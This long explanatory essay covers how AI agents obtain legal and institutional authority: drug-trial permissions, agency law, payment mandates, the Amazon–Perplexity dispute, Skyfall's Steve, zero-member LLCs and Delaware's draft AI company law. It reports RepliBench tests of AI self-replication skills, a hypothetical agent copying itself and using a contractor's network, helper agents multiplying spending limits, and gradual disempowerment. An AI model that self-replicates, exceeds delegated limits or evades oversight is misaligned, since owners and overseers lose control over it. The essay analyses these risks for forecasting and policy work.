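Differences in management alone can make institutional delays much longer or shorter. In *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials*, Hillery, Majkowski and colleagues (2025) followed 308 site openings in 13 trials. Six trials used a fixed plan of parallel tasks, a tracking system and a coordinator who met each site's team weekly, and their sites opened in a median of 133 days. In four others, the trial leaders preferred to let sites set their own pace, and the median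 was 277 days. The trials weren't randomly assigned to these methods, and two of the six that used the fixed plan were for COVID-19. Still, each of the six had a shorter median than any of the four.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that much of the delay is institutional. HHS reports that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of a final study plan. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the official Karim Mikhail writes that first-stage trials may take up to two years in the United States but finish in nine months in China. People in China presumably don't metabolize drugs any faster, so most of that gap is probably institutional. The comparison may overstate the gap, though, because "up to two years" describes a slow American trial and Mikhail was arguing for reform.

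People often mistake rules for physical laws. Animal tests take months for biological reasons, but FDA decides how many a company needs. It has traditionally expected results from two species for most pills. In April 2026, BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026) reported that FDA planned to accept validated non-animal methods instead of some of these tests, and that the plan could take years to implement. In September, FDA issued a rule that recognises such methods in its regulations but leaves its standards of evidence unchanged. A forecast for 2030 should therefore not assume either that today's animal tests will still be compulsory or that they will have gone.

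### Emergency approvals

The FDA can move much faster than its ordinary timetable. If a patient cannot wait for the paperwork, an official may give permission by telephone for treatment with an unapproved drug, and the doctor or sponsor then has 15 working days to send the written application. The patient must have a serious disease with no satisfactory alternative treatment.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of institutions shortening their own delays on a large scale. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. By January 2021, two vaccines still in final-phase trials had emergency authorisation, which allows temporary use of an unlicensed vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorisation on 20 November 2020 and received it three weeks later, about eleven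 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Some of that eleven-month wait was hard to shorten. Volunteers received their two Pfizer doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a median of at least two months' observation after the second. Officials could have asked for less, but they would have known less about the vaccine's safety. So even a physical delay depends partly on how much evidence people require.

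The vaccine trials are better evidence of how fast institutions can move than of how fast they usually do. Overlapping the phases meant spending money on later trials before the earlier ones had shown whether they were worthwhile, and governments accepted this because thousands of people were dying every day. To apply the same timetable to the heart pill, a forecaster would need a reason to expect similar urgency from officials and hospitals. Without one, it is safer to use ordinary durations as the main estimate and the emergency ones as the fast end of the range. The list of permissions also stayed largely the same during the emergency. The vaccine trials still had sponsors, investigators and ethics boards, and the FDA still had to give permission.

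### Looking for a shorter list

Many acts need no permission. The AI system needed no licence to design the pill, and its owner can publish the design, since eCFR expressly leaves scientific exchange about trial drugs unrestricted. Laboratory and animal tests do not need an IND either, although whoever ships the drug must label it correctly and take care that the recipient regularly does such work. For the claim that an AI-designed drug will shrink tumours in mice by next summer, the list therefore consists mostly of a manufacturer, a willing laboratory and a way to pay them.

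A judge should also check whether a different act would achieve a similar result. If the claim does not specify the United States, the company could run its first trial in Australia and later submit the results to FDA. Or the AI system might notice that a blood-pressure pill already on the market also treats heart failure. The IND rules do not cover a doctor's use of an approved drug for a new purpose, so a patient could get the pill the same day if a doctor agreed to prescribe it. Showing that it works would still require a trial and an ethics board's approval, but the trial might not need an IND if it did not significantly increase the drug's risks and nobody planned to use the results to change the label or the advertising.

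## Checking whether a person or company can lend its authority

If a company's AI system designs a drug, the company can sponsor the trial, pay the bills and sign the hospital contracts in its own name. An AI system can get many other permissions the same way. Delegated authority is permission from a person or company to act in its name, within limits and usually revocable. AI agents (software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal) ordinarily rely on it to buy or book anything.

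Lending is the default mainly because whoever wants the work done can let an AI agent use an existing name and bank account without any change in the law. Lending also suits the other party to the deal, such as a supplier who needs someone to sue over an unpaid invoice. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, argues that institutions identify people so that somebody can answer for an act later. A machine cannot bear the consequences, so its acts have to be traceable to a human or a company that can.

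### AI agents without a lender

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how much AI models can do without a person or company lending them its authority. Its *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, measures the skills a model would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. The seven models tested were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at an identity check of the kind banks use to establish who a customer is. The Institute concluded that the models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without human help, though it expected later models to do much better.

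It is unclear how well models can pass the identity check at the end of 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two models scored over 60% on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations by summer 2025, while the best model of early 2023 had scored under 5%. The report gives no separate figure for the identity check, and there seems to be no public 2026 score for it either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research from October 2026 on whether models could copy themselves without a data centre, but that is a different skill from satisfying a bank. The complete failure of April 2025 is too old to show that current models would fail the same test, and a judge should probably assume that they would do considerably better.

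Passing the test would still mean less than it seems to, because the Institute used a simplified simulation and a real bank can keep monitoring an account after opening it. As *Shogun* showed, deceiving a credit check can give access without standing. If the bank discovers that its customer does not exist, it can freeze the account, and nobody can go to court to get the money back. A willing company can instead give an AI agent the use of an account that the bank has no reason to close.

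### Agency law, step by step

The law of agency covers people who act for others. The person who acts is called the agent (here, the legal agent), and the person represented is the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the American definition, under which the principal agrees that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so.

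**Actual authority** comes from what the principal tells the legal agent, plus whatever the legal agent can reasonably take to be included. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service charges $75. A legal agent who distrusts the Postal Service may reasonably choose UPS, even if the principal never mentioned it. If the legal agent spends $150 and this exceeds the authority given, the legal agent owes the extra $50.

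**Apparent authority** depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal has said or done. Suppose a stationer has taken orders from a firm's office manager for three years. If the firm privately tells the manager to stop ordering and the manager orders again, the firm still has to pay, because its own conduct led the stationer to trust the manager. A stranger who tells the stationer that she buys for the firm has no apparent authority, because the firm has done nothing to support her claim.

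**Ratification** is approval after the event. A principal who learns the important facts and accepts an unauthorised deal makes it binding from the start. The principal must accept the whole deal, including the bad terms. Keeping and using goods received under the deal often counts as acceptance.

When a legal agent names the principal and stays within the authority given, the contract is normally between the principal and the outsider, and the agent is not a party to it. If the agent conceals that there is a principal, the agent becomes a party too. If the agent had no authority, so that the principal owes nothing, the agent is liable to the outsider for having implied that the authority existed.

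Software doesn't fit this scheme, because it can't consent to the relationship, owe duties or pay the $50. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But the company supplying the software can be a legal agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed in 2024 that a firm supplying AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employers' agent.

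A seller dealing with an AI agent has one fewer party to sue. If a human buyer exceeds her authority and her employer escapes the contract, the seller can pursue the buyer, but if the buyer is an AI agent, the seller can pursue only its user or its supplier. Sellers therefore have a reason to refuse an AI agent's orders unless its user accepts responsibility for all of them.

A human legal agent also owes the principal loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe a shopper who asks for an item under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, and the shopper may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach that duty of loyalty, but a spending limit alone would not flag the purchase.

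### Contracts and mistakes made by software

American contract statutes dealt with automated buying long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is similarly not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind. Despite the name, the statutes treat an electronic agent as a means through which its user acts, not as a legal agent.

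In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may copy into their own law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, a seller would have difficulty relying on an automated order for 10,000 desks from a four-person dental practice.

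A bad trade made by software can be hard to undo. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but the majority held that it had no right to do so. The majority considered what the program's author had known or believed, since the program itself had no knowledge or beliefs.

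In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies, so the case does not decide when a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. It is also a small-claims decision that other courts need not follow.

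California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, extends the same approach to harm more generally. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest liability by arguing that the system did not cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Credentials and payment mandates

A shop that receives an order from a program needs to know who authorized the order and up to what amount. One way to show this is with a credential, a digital record that the authorizing person or company signs with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the record.

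*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes such a record in a white paper for ChainIT, a company that sells this kind of system. The record identifies the principal and the AI agent, and specifies the permitted purpose, the payees, the limits per transaction and in total, the dates, the conditions for revocation, and whether the AI agent may pass its authority on. The AI agent acts alone within those limits, but a person with independent authority has to approve the exact transaction if it involves a new payee or a larger sum. The recipient also has to check that the authority is still current, because a genuine record may describe permission that the principal has since withdrawn.

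A signed payment mandate applies the idea to a purchase. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a purchase made while the buyer is away works roughly like this:

1. The buyer signs an instruction in advance, such as "running shoes, size 9, under $120, by Friday".
2. The AI agent looks for a match, and the seller returns a signed basket with the items and the price.
3. If the basket fits the instruction, the AI agent can pay. If the seller is unsure, it can ask the buyer to confirm.
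4. The card network or bank receives a record that an AI agent was involved.
5. If the buyer later complains, the parties can compare the basket with the signed instruction.

When the buyer is present, they sign the final basket instead. ChainIT's design protects this kind of approval with a short code computed from the payee, the amount and the other details. If anyone changes the destination account after the buyer approves, the code changes and the payment should fail.

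A signature proves only that somebody used a key, so it can be valid even if the signer had no right to grant the authority. If a junior clerk signs a mandate for $50,000 that only the finance director may approve, every check on the signature will still succeed. Blycha and colleagues criticize current protocols on these grounds, because they can show that an AI agent had technical permission but not who is legally responsible or whether that person validly granted the authority. They propose their own legal registry to fill this gap, so they have an interest in the gap being large. But the distinction is sound, and Hohfeld drew the same one between being able to do something and having the legal power to do it.

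### A purchase within the limit and one beyond it

Suppose a dental practice gives an AI agent a credential to buy office supplies from three named suppliers, up to $500 an order and $2,000 a month, until 31 December. By 20 November the agent has spent $1,300.

It then orders $420 of printer cartridges from one of the three. The order is within the $500 limit and brings the month's total to $1,720. The payment goes through without anyone at the practice looking at it. The practice owns the cartridges and owes $420, just as if the dentist had bought them.

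Next, the AI agent tries to buy a $640 desk. This breaks both limits, so the payment system should hold the order until somebody with authority decides. If the dentist approves it, the practice has bought a desk in the ordinary way. If the control fails and the order goes through, the result depends largely on what the seller knew. The table applies the rules for human legal agents.

| What the seller had seen | Must the practice pay? |
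|---|---|
| The credential, with its $500 limit | Probably not, unless the practice ratifies the order, for example by keeping the desk |
| A practice account through which it had accepted and paid for similar orders from the AI agent | Probably, because the practice's own conduct suggested that the AI agent had authority |
| Only the AI agent's claim to be buying for the practice | Probably not, though the seller may have no one else to sue |

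These answers are less certain than they would be for a human office manager. A court that treats the AI agent strictly as a tool might hold the practice to all three orders, reasoning that people are responsible for what their tools do. Showing the seller the limit is therefore a sensible precaution for the practice, however the courts rule.

Blackburn and colleagues point out that a spending limit can also fail when orders arrive together. After the cartridges, the practice has $280 left for the month. If two $200 orders are each checked against that balance before either is paid, both pass, and the practice overspends by $120. Reserving the money first prevents this, because reserving $200 for the first order leaves only $80, and the second order fails.

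### When the other side refuses

Authority from a principal doesn't oblige anyone else to deal with an AI agent. Kurz notes that even in a society without lies, a border guard could believe everything a traveller said and still turn her away. Others can likewise turn away an AI agent whose credential is perfect.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is the leading American example. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, browse products and begin a purchase. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop, accusing it of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent.

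Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could shut out a third party even though users had willingly given that party their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. Higher-court stays kept the order from taking effect, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

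On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court had not previously faced the question of whether an AI agent's browsing counts as unauthorised access. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the court took that to mean a person or an organisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its conclusion that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before the court, the customer, rather than Perplexity, had used the tool to access Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using AI agents.

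On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

But the ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" in the hacking statutes. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and they add in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a supplier that does more to help its users might itself become the one gaining access, though nobody knows how much more help that would take. He also leaves open whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against the customers.

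Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

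The blocking matters more to a forecast than the lawsuit does. The courts took about nine months to decide that Perplexity itself was probably not breaking the hacking laws, but Amazon started turning Muse away without needing a judgment. The refusal does not have to be permanent. Amazon compares AI shopping services to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part, so an AI company may be able to gain access by agreeing terms. Whether AI agents will handle half of online shopping by 2028 therefore depends on how many large shops agree, as well as on how well the agents shop.

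### Three businesses run by Steve-001

A person or company can more easily lend authority over a business it owns. On 9 November 2026, the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI introduced Steve, a group of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses the company has bought. The businesses already had customers and products, so Steve did not have to persuade anyone to recognise a new actor. *Beyond the Next Word*, an article by NextView, one of Skyfall's investors, described a plan in which humans would sign the legal paperwork, set up the first systems and file the taxes, while the AI handled pricing, growth and operations.

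Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the decision against rules. It can let the action run, let it run and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For example, an owner might allow automatic refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. The owner sets some rules, and others are learnt over time. Steve can also rewrite parts of its own code, but Skyfall AI says these changes must stay within the owner's limits. Anyone assessing such a system would want to know whether a learnt rule can loosen one the owner set.

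The results so far are mixed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%. Another's revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase, although Skyfall AI says it had been declining for five years and has now stabilised. Steve had been running the third for only a week. These are the company's own figures for two businesses over a little more than two months, with no human manager for comparison. Small companies can also double their revenue by gaining a few customers. The experiment is good evidence that an owner can hand over most daily decisions to AI agents, but weak evidence that the agents make them better than people would.

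### How delegation fails

An AI agent can go beyond what its principal wanted without breaking any written rule. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Its user presumably never thought to set a maximum price, and a human shopper would probably have called the user before buying. Tighter limits prevent such mistakes, but they also leave more decisions to the principal, who was using the agent to save time.

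Authority can also be lost when AI agents pass work to one another. A human legal agent generally needs the principal's permission to appoint a substitute. An AI agent may start several helpers in a second, and the record of who authorised what may stop at the first. If a company allows an AI agent to spend $500, and the agent starts five helpers that each apply that limit separately, the helpers could spend $2,500 in total while each transaction looks correct on its own. *Who is the 'I' in AI* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying every AI agent to an accountable human for a limited time. The threats it lists include overspending a budget and continuing to act after permission has ended. Steve had a harmless version of the problem when its growth and engineering agents kept handing the same website update back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to make it.

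Some principals do not know that they have lent their authority. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations contain AI agents that nobody formally approved, and that directors are often unaware of them, but they give no survey to support this. They argue that ignorance would not necessarily protect a director, because directors are expected to find out what the company is doing.

The most common failure, which Narayanan and Kapoor warned about, is that the owner approves requests without reading them. If AI agents send a manager 400 requests a day and each needs 30 seconds of review, the manager must spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on them. Few managers will keep that up after a month in which nearly every request was fine. If the company raises the approval threshold so that only 20 requests reach the manager, review takes ten minutes and is much more likely to happen, but the other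 380 go through unseen. Spot-checking a random few of those would take little time. A judge who hears that "a human approves every decision" should ask how many decisions there are and how often the human says no.

### Losing control without a seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that delegation of this routine kind could eventually leave people with little control over their societies, even if no AI system ever disobeys or seizes anything. Their premise is that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need humans. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so states have to keep enough people reasonably content. If AI systems take over the work, that dependence weakens. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, since a firm that insists on slower human decisions loses business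 to one that does not. The effects also spread, because firms that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it. People would keep their votes and shares, but these would have less and less effect.

Some evidence supports the first step. The AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that let AI systems carry out financial tasks. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools allowed AI agents to execute transactions rather than only read data. But the Institute did not count the transactions people made with these tools, and the later steps of the argument remain a forecast.

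One reply is that a principal who lends authority can still revoke it. The law attributes an AI agent's acts to its user, and rules such as AB 316 give the user a reason to monitor it. People could also use AI agents to monitor other AI agents and to learn how a proposed law or contract would affect them. Someone with a loyal and competent AI adviser might have more control than most citizens have now. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, which would preserve some of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues think will vanish.

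This reply is convincing about a single owner with a handful of AI agents. It is less convincing about a whole industry, because an owner may have the right to revoke but depend too heavily on the agents to use it. Imagine a company whose AI agents process 5,000 invoices a week, and whose ten clerks could each process 60 a day. Over five days the clerks could handle 3,000, so switching off the AI agents would be painful but possible. If only two clerks remain three years later, they could handle just 600, or 12% of the work, even though the company's legal right to revoke hasn't changed. Companies could measure this change by suspending their AI agents for a day each year and counting how much of the work still gets done.

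## Checking whether an AI can operate through a company

An AI system has only the authority that others give it, and they can take it back. Blycha and colleagues note that the law has not so far treated any AI system as a legal person, a human or entity that can hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. But a company is a legal person, and software can run one.

Steve already does this for Skyfall AI. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The shop opened in April 2026 without any special law for AI companies. A claim that an AI system will manage a business by 2028 is therefore easy to accept, but a claim that one will have a company no human owns or can close is much harder to judge.

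### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described the best-known route in a 2014 article, "Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC". A limited liability company (LLC) is a common American business form whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts. An operating agreement, which the members can write more or less as they like, governs how it runs. Bayern's argument has three steps:

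1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She resigns, and the company carries on with no members.

The second step has ordinary precedents in contracts, which often give legal effect to the state of a thing. A crop insurance policy can pay out when a rain gauge shows less than 20 millimetres for the month, without making the gauge a party to the policy. An operating agreement could likewise provide that the company accepts an offer whenever the program's output is "accept".

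The third step is more doubtful. Under a model statute that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that this is only a default, because the statute doesn't list it among the rules an operating agreement cannot change. Delaware's LLC statute is stricter, since a company there dissolves when it has no members unless somebody takes the last member's place.

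For states that require an LLC to have a member, Bayern proposed a variant in which the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a legal person as its member, but no human owns either. Both would be algorithmic entities, meaning legal entities in which software makes the decisions instead of people.

### Whether courts would allow it

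Critics replied that judges would find a way to refuse. They argued that a company with nobody in it is far from anything courts have dealt with, that judges may be afraid of what such companies would do, and that the law exists to serve human beings. In a 2019 essay, "Are Autonomous Entities Possible?", Bayern answered that overturning a business structure that a statute permits is much harder than his critics supposed. Business law has also always grown by small extensions, and he thinks this would be another. A judge who wanted a human in charge would also struggle to say how much human involvement is enough. For example, if a company needed a human member, the judge would have to decide whether someone who had promised to follow the program's advice in everything would qualify.

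The last argument is good, but it does not prove as much as Bayern needs. A judge could reject a company with no members, which is easy to identify, without deciding the harder case of an inattentive owner. Bayern's point that such a structure is hard to challenge seems stronger. Somebody has to bring the case, and an unpaid supplier would usually prefer a valid company with money in it to a ruling that the company never existed.

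*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that American states have broad discretion over which entities to make legal persons. It also cites a 2021 survey of court decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personhood. The survey is only indirect evidence against Bayern's argument, because an LLC is already a legal person and he does not ask courts to create a new kind.

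No court seems to have ruled on a zero-member company run by software. A forecast that depends on such a company should include a sizeable chance that the structure fails in law. It should also reflect that few people are likely to try it, because a company whose human owner leaves the software alone is easier to set up and works almost as well.

### Why one state cannot easily stop it

The law professor Lynn LoPucki agreed with Bayern about the law and found this alarming. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Fear of prison restrains most human bosses. A company would also give a program an identity, so that it could trade and build up wealth without anyone realising it was software.

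LoPucki gave several reasons why governments would struggle to respond. Software could lawfully control most kinds of entity in most countries, so the problem extends beyond American LLCs. Governments, especially in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. A company can also move its registration to another state quickly and cheaply. And states compete for registrations, so one that bans algorithmic entities may lose the fees to one that does not.

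Delaware provides some support for the point about fees. The state collects more than $2 billion a year in corporate taxes and fees, roughly a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The official promoting a new type of AI company there has mentioned the formation fees such companies could bring in.

The claim about crime is weaker. Criminals already obtain companies through people who lend their names, so an algorithmic entity would have to offer something that those companies do not. Moving a company's registration also leaves its warehouse, customers and bank where they were, and the authorities in those places can still act against it. LoPucki's argument is most convincing for a business that exists only online and takes payment in cryptocurrency. It also concerns what states can do alone, and Congress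 could bind all of them.

### The A-corp

Some scholars would rather design a company for AI systems than wait for one to emerge from a loophole. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A user asks an AI agent to improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later, the FBI visits the user because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and no company acknowledges the one that authorised the routing as its own.

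Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AI agents in two. Thin identity means connecting each thing an AI agent does to a human principal, much as identity checks at banks connect payments to people. Thick identity means sorting AI agents into lasting units, each with consistent goals. The law needs thin identity to find a responsible human, and thick identity to direct a penalty at the AI system that misbehaved. If an agent has been copied seventeen times, for instance, it is not obvious whether the original and its copies are one wrongdoer or eighteen.

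The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems. Every act of the A-corp would have to carry the certificate. If an AI system placed an order without it, the order would be what Austin called a misfire, because the A-corp would legally have done nothing.

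The certificate addresses thin identity well when the other side wants a valid deal, because a supplier who hopes to be paid will refuse an order that lacks one. It does much less to prevent harm that needs no agreement, including the harm in the story. Nobody needs a certificate to log in to a contractor's router with its default password. The article says voluntary adoption would not be enough and considers legal mandates, but these would work only if the firms that rent out computers refused customers without a certificate.

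### Whether owning property would make an AI system careful

The argument for thick identity is based on incentives. AI systems need money, energy and above all computing power to achieve almost any goal. If an A-corp owns these resources, the AI systems that manage it have a reason to protect them. The systems will share control only with others that have the same goals, and will avoid lawsuits that would cost the company money. A-corps that choose their managers badly will run out of resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues stress that the argument does not require the AI systems to be conscious or to care about the law.

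The threat of damages deters an A-corp only if it has enough to lose. Suppose it can gain $50,000 by illegally copying a rival's product, with a 20% chance of being caught and ordered to pay $300,000. The expected cost is $60,000, so a manager who weighs cost against gain won't copy the product. But if the A-corp owns only $100,000, it can't lose more than that, so the expected cost falls to $20,000 and copying becomes worthwhile. With these figures, the A-corp needs at least $250,000 in assets for the threat to deter it.

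Human owners might keep A-corps poor on purpose. Claudio Zucca notes in a paper abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose an owner runs 100 AI agents, any of which might cause a $1 million accident. If they all belong to one company with $2 million, the first victim receives full compensation. If each agent has its own company with $20,000, the total capital is the same, but the victim receives only 2% of the loss.

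Zucca adds that many entities would run on the same underlying model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them. Insurance is poorly suited to this risk because it relies on most customers not having accidents at the same time. The company that built the model is best placed to prevent the defect, but under current liability rules it would bear only a small part of the cost.

How much a lawsuit deters an AI manager also depends on its goals. One that wants to make money for decades has a lot to lose, but one that only wants to finish a task by Friday would lose nothing it cares about if a court emptied the account the following year. Selection among companies does not solve this, because competition removes those that waste resources, and some illegal conduct is profitable. Human-run companies have faced the same incentives for centuries and still break the law when the fine is smaller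 than the profit. Property would probably make some AI systems more careful, but legislators should treat it as an addition to human oversight, not a replacement.

### Delaware's draft

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the AIC and act as its legal agent, a role software cannot currently hold. The AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

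Each AIC must have exactly one member. The draft blocks both of Bayern's routes, since one AIC may not own another and an AIC without a member is dissolved. The operating agreement may not change that rule. But the member may be an ordinary Delaware LLC, so someone would have to check who owns that LLC.

A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, decides who may take part, and six must agree. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, which it can extend once by up to 30 more. Applicants cannot appeal a refusal.

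The member must put in enough cash to keep the AIC's net assets above a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and the AIC has assets of $400,000 and debts of $320,000. Its net assets are $80,000, so the member must add just over $20,000, and a creditor may enforce that obligation. While the shortfall lasts, the member also loses its protection against the argument that the AIC was merely its instrument.

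The applicant must swear that it can terminate the AI agent. The official running the programme may suspend a test and order the AIC dissolved if they have reasonable grounds to believe the AIC is breaking the law or harming the public.

**Exemptions.** An applicant may ask to be excused from particular rules or licences, but the committee can't grant the request unless the agency responsible for the rule agrees. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply.

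**Duration.** The programme would last 30 months, each test could last up to 24, and the whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment.

Smaller provisions limit the AI agent further. Only the member may bring a lawsuit in the AIC's name, so if a customer refused to pay, the AI agent would have to ask the member to sue. Read literally, the draft also allows an AIC to test its services only on other organisations, because it defines a counterparty as an entity and excludes individuals from that term. The AIC would have to tell each organisation in advance that the test was temporary and that Delaware did not endorse it.

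The draft also addresses the difficulty in *Quoine*, where the judges had to determine the state of mind of a program's author. The draft presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its acts. That would help a victim who had to prove that the AIC meant to deceive.

The strongest criticism is that an AIC overprotects the humans who profit from it. The member is normally not liable for the AIC's debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business that the member should have known was outside the stated purpose. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this protection excessively generous. An applicant to the programme must itself be an entity, so the people behind it would usually have two layers of limited liability. Supporters reply with the argument also made for thin identity,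 that an AIC would make an AI agent's acts traceable and give victims something to sue.

Nobody can form an AIC yet. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation. On 19 November, Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. TechSpot expects a bill next year. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it would impose a tax.

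Under these rules, if the bill became law on 30 June 2027, the programme would have to start by the end of that year and would finish around the end of June 2030. A test that began after June 2028 would not have its full 24 months. An AI agent could therefore legally manage an AIC by the end of 2027 only if nearly everything went right, but the end of 2028 is plausible if the bill passes at all.

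### Argentina, and the states that deny AI personhood

Argentina's proposal uses more dramatic language. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) recounts that President Javier Milei outlined "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026. Argentina's bill, however, still requires human representatives. Delaware's draft also provides for a human contact, but that person represents the owner, while the AI agent acts for the company. Neither proposal would let AI own companies, and software could make a company's decisions without either.

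The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that a country that grants AI systems legal personhood could end up as an "AI state", with non-human corporations in effect ruling its people. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, pursuing profit regardless of the damage to human life. This is a fair point about companies' goals, but when a company depends on human staff, they can refuse to do something.

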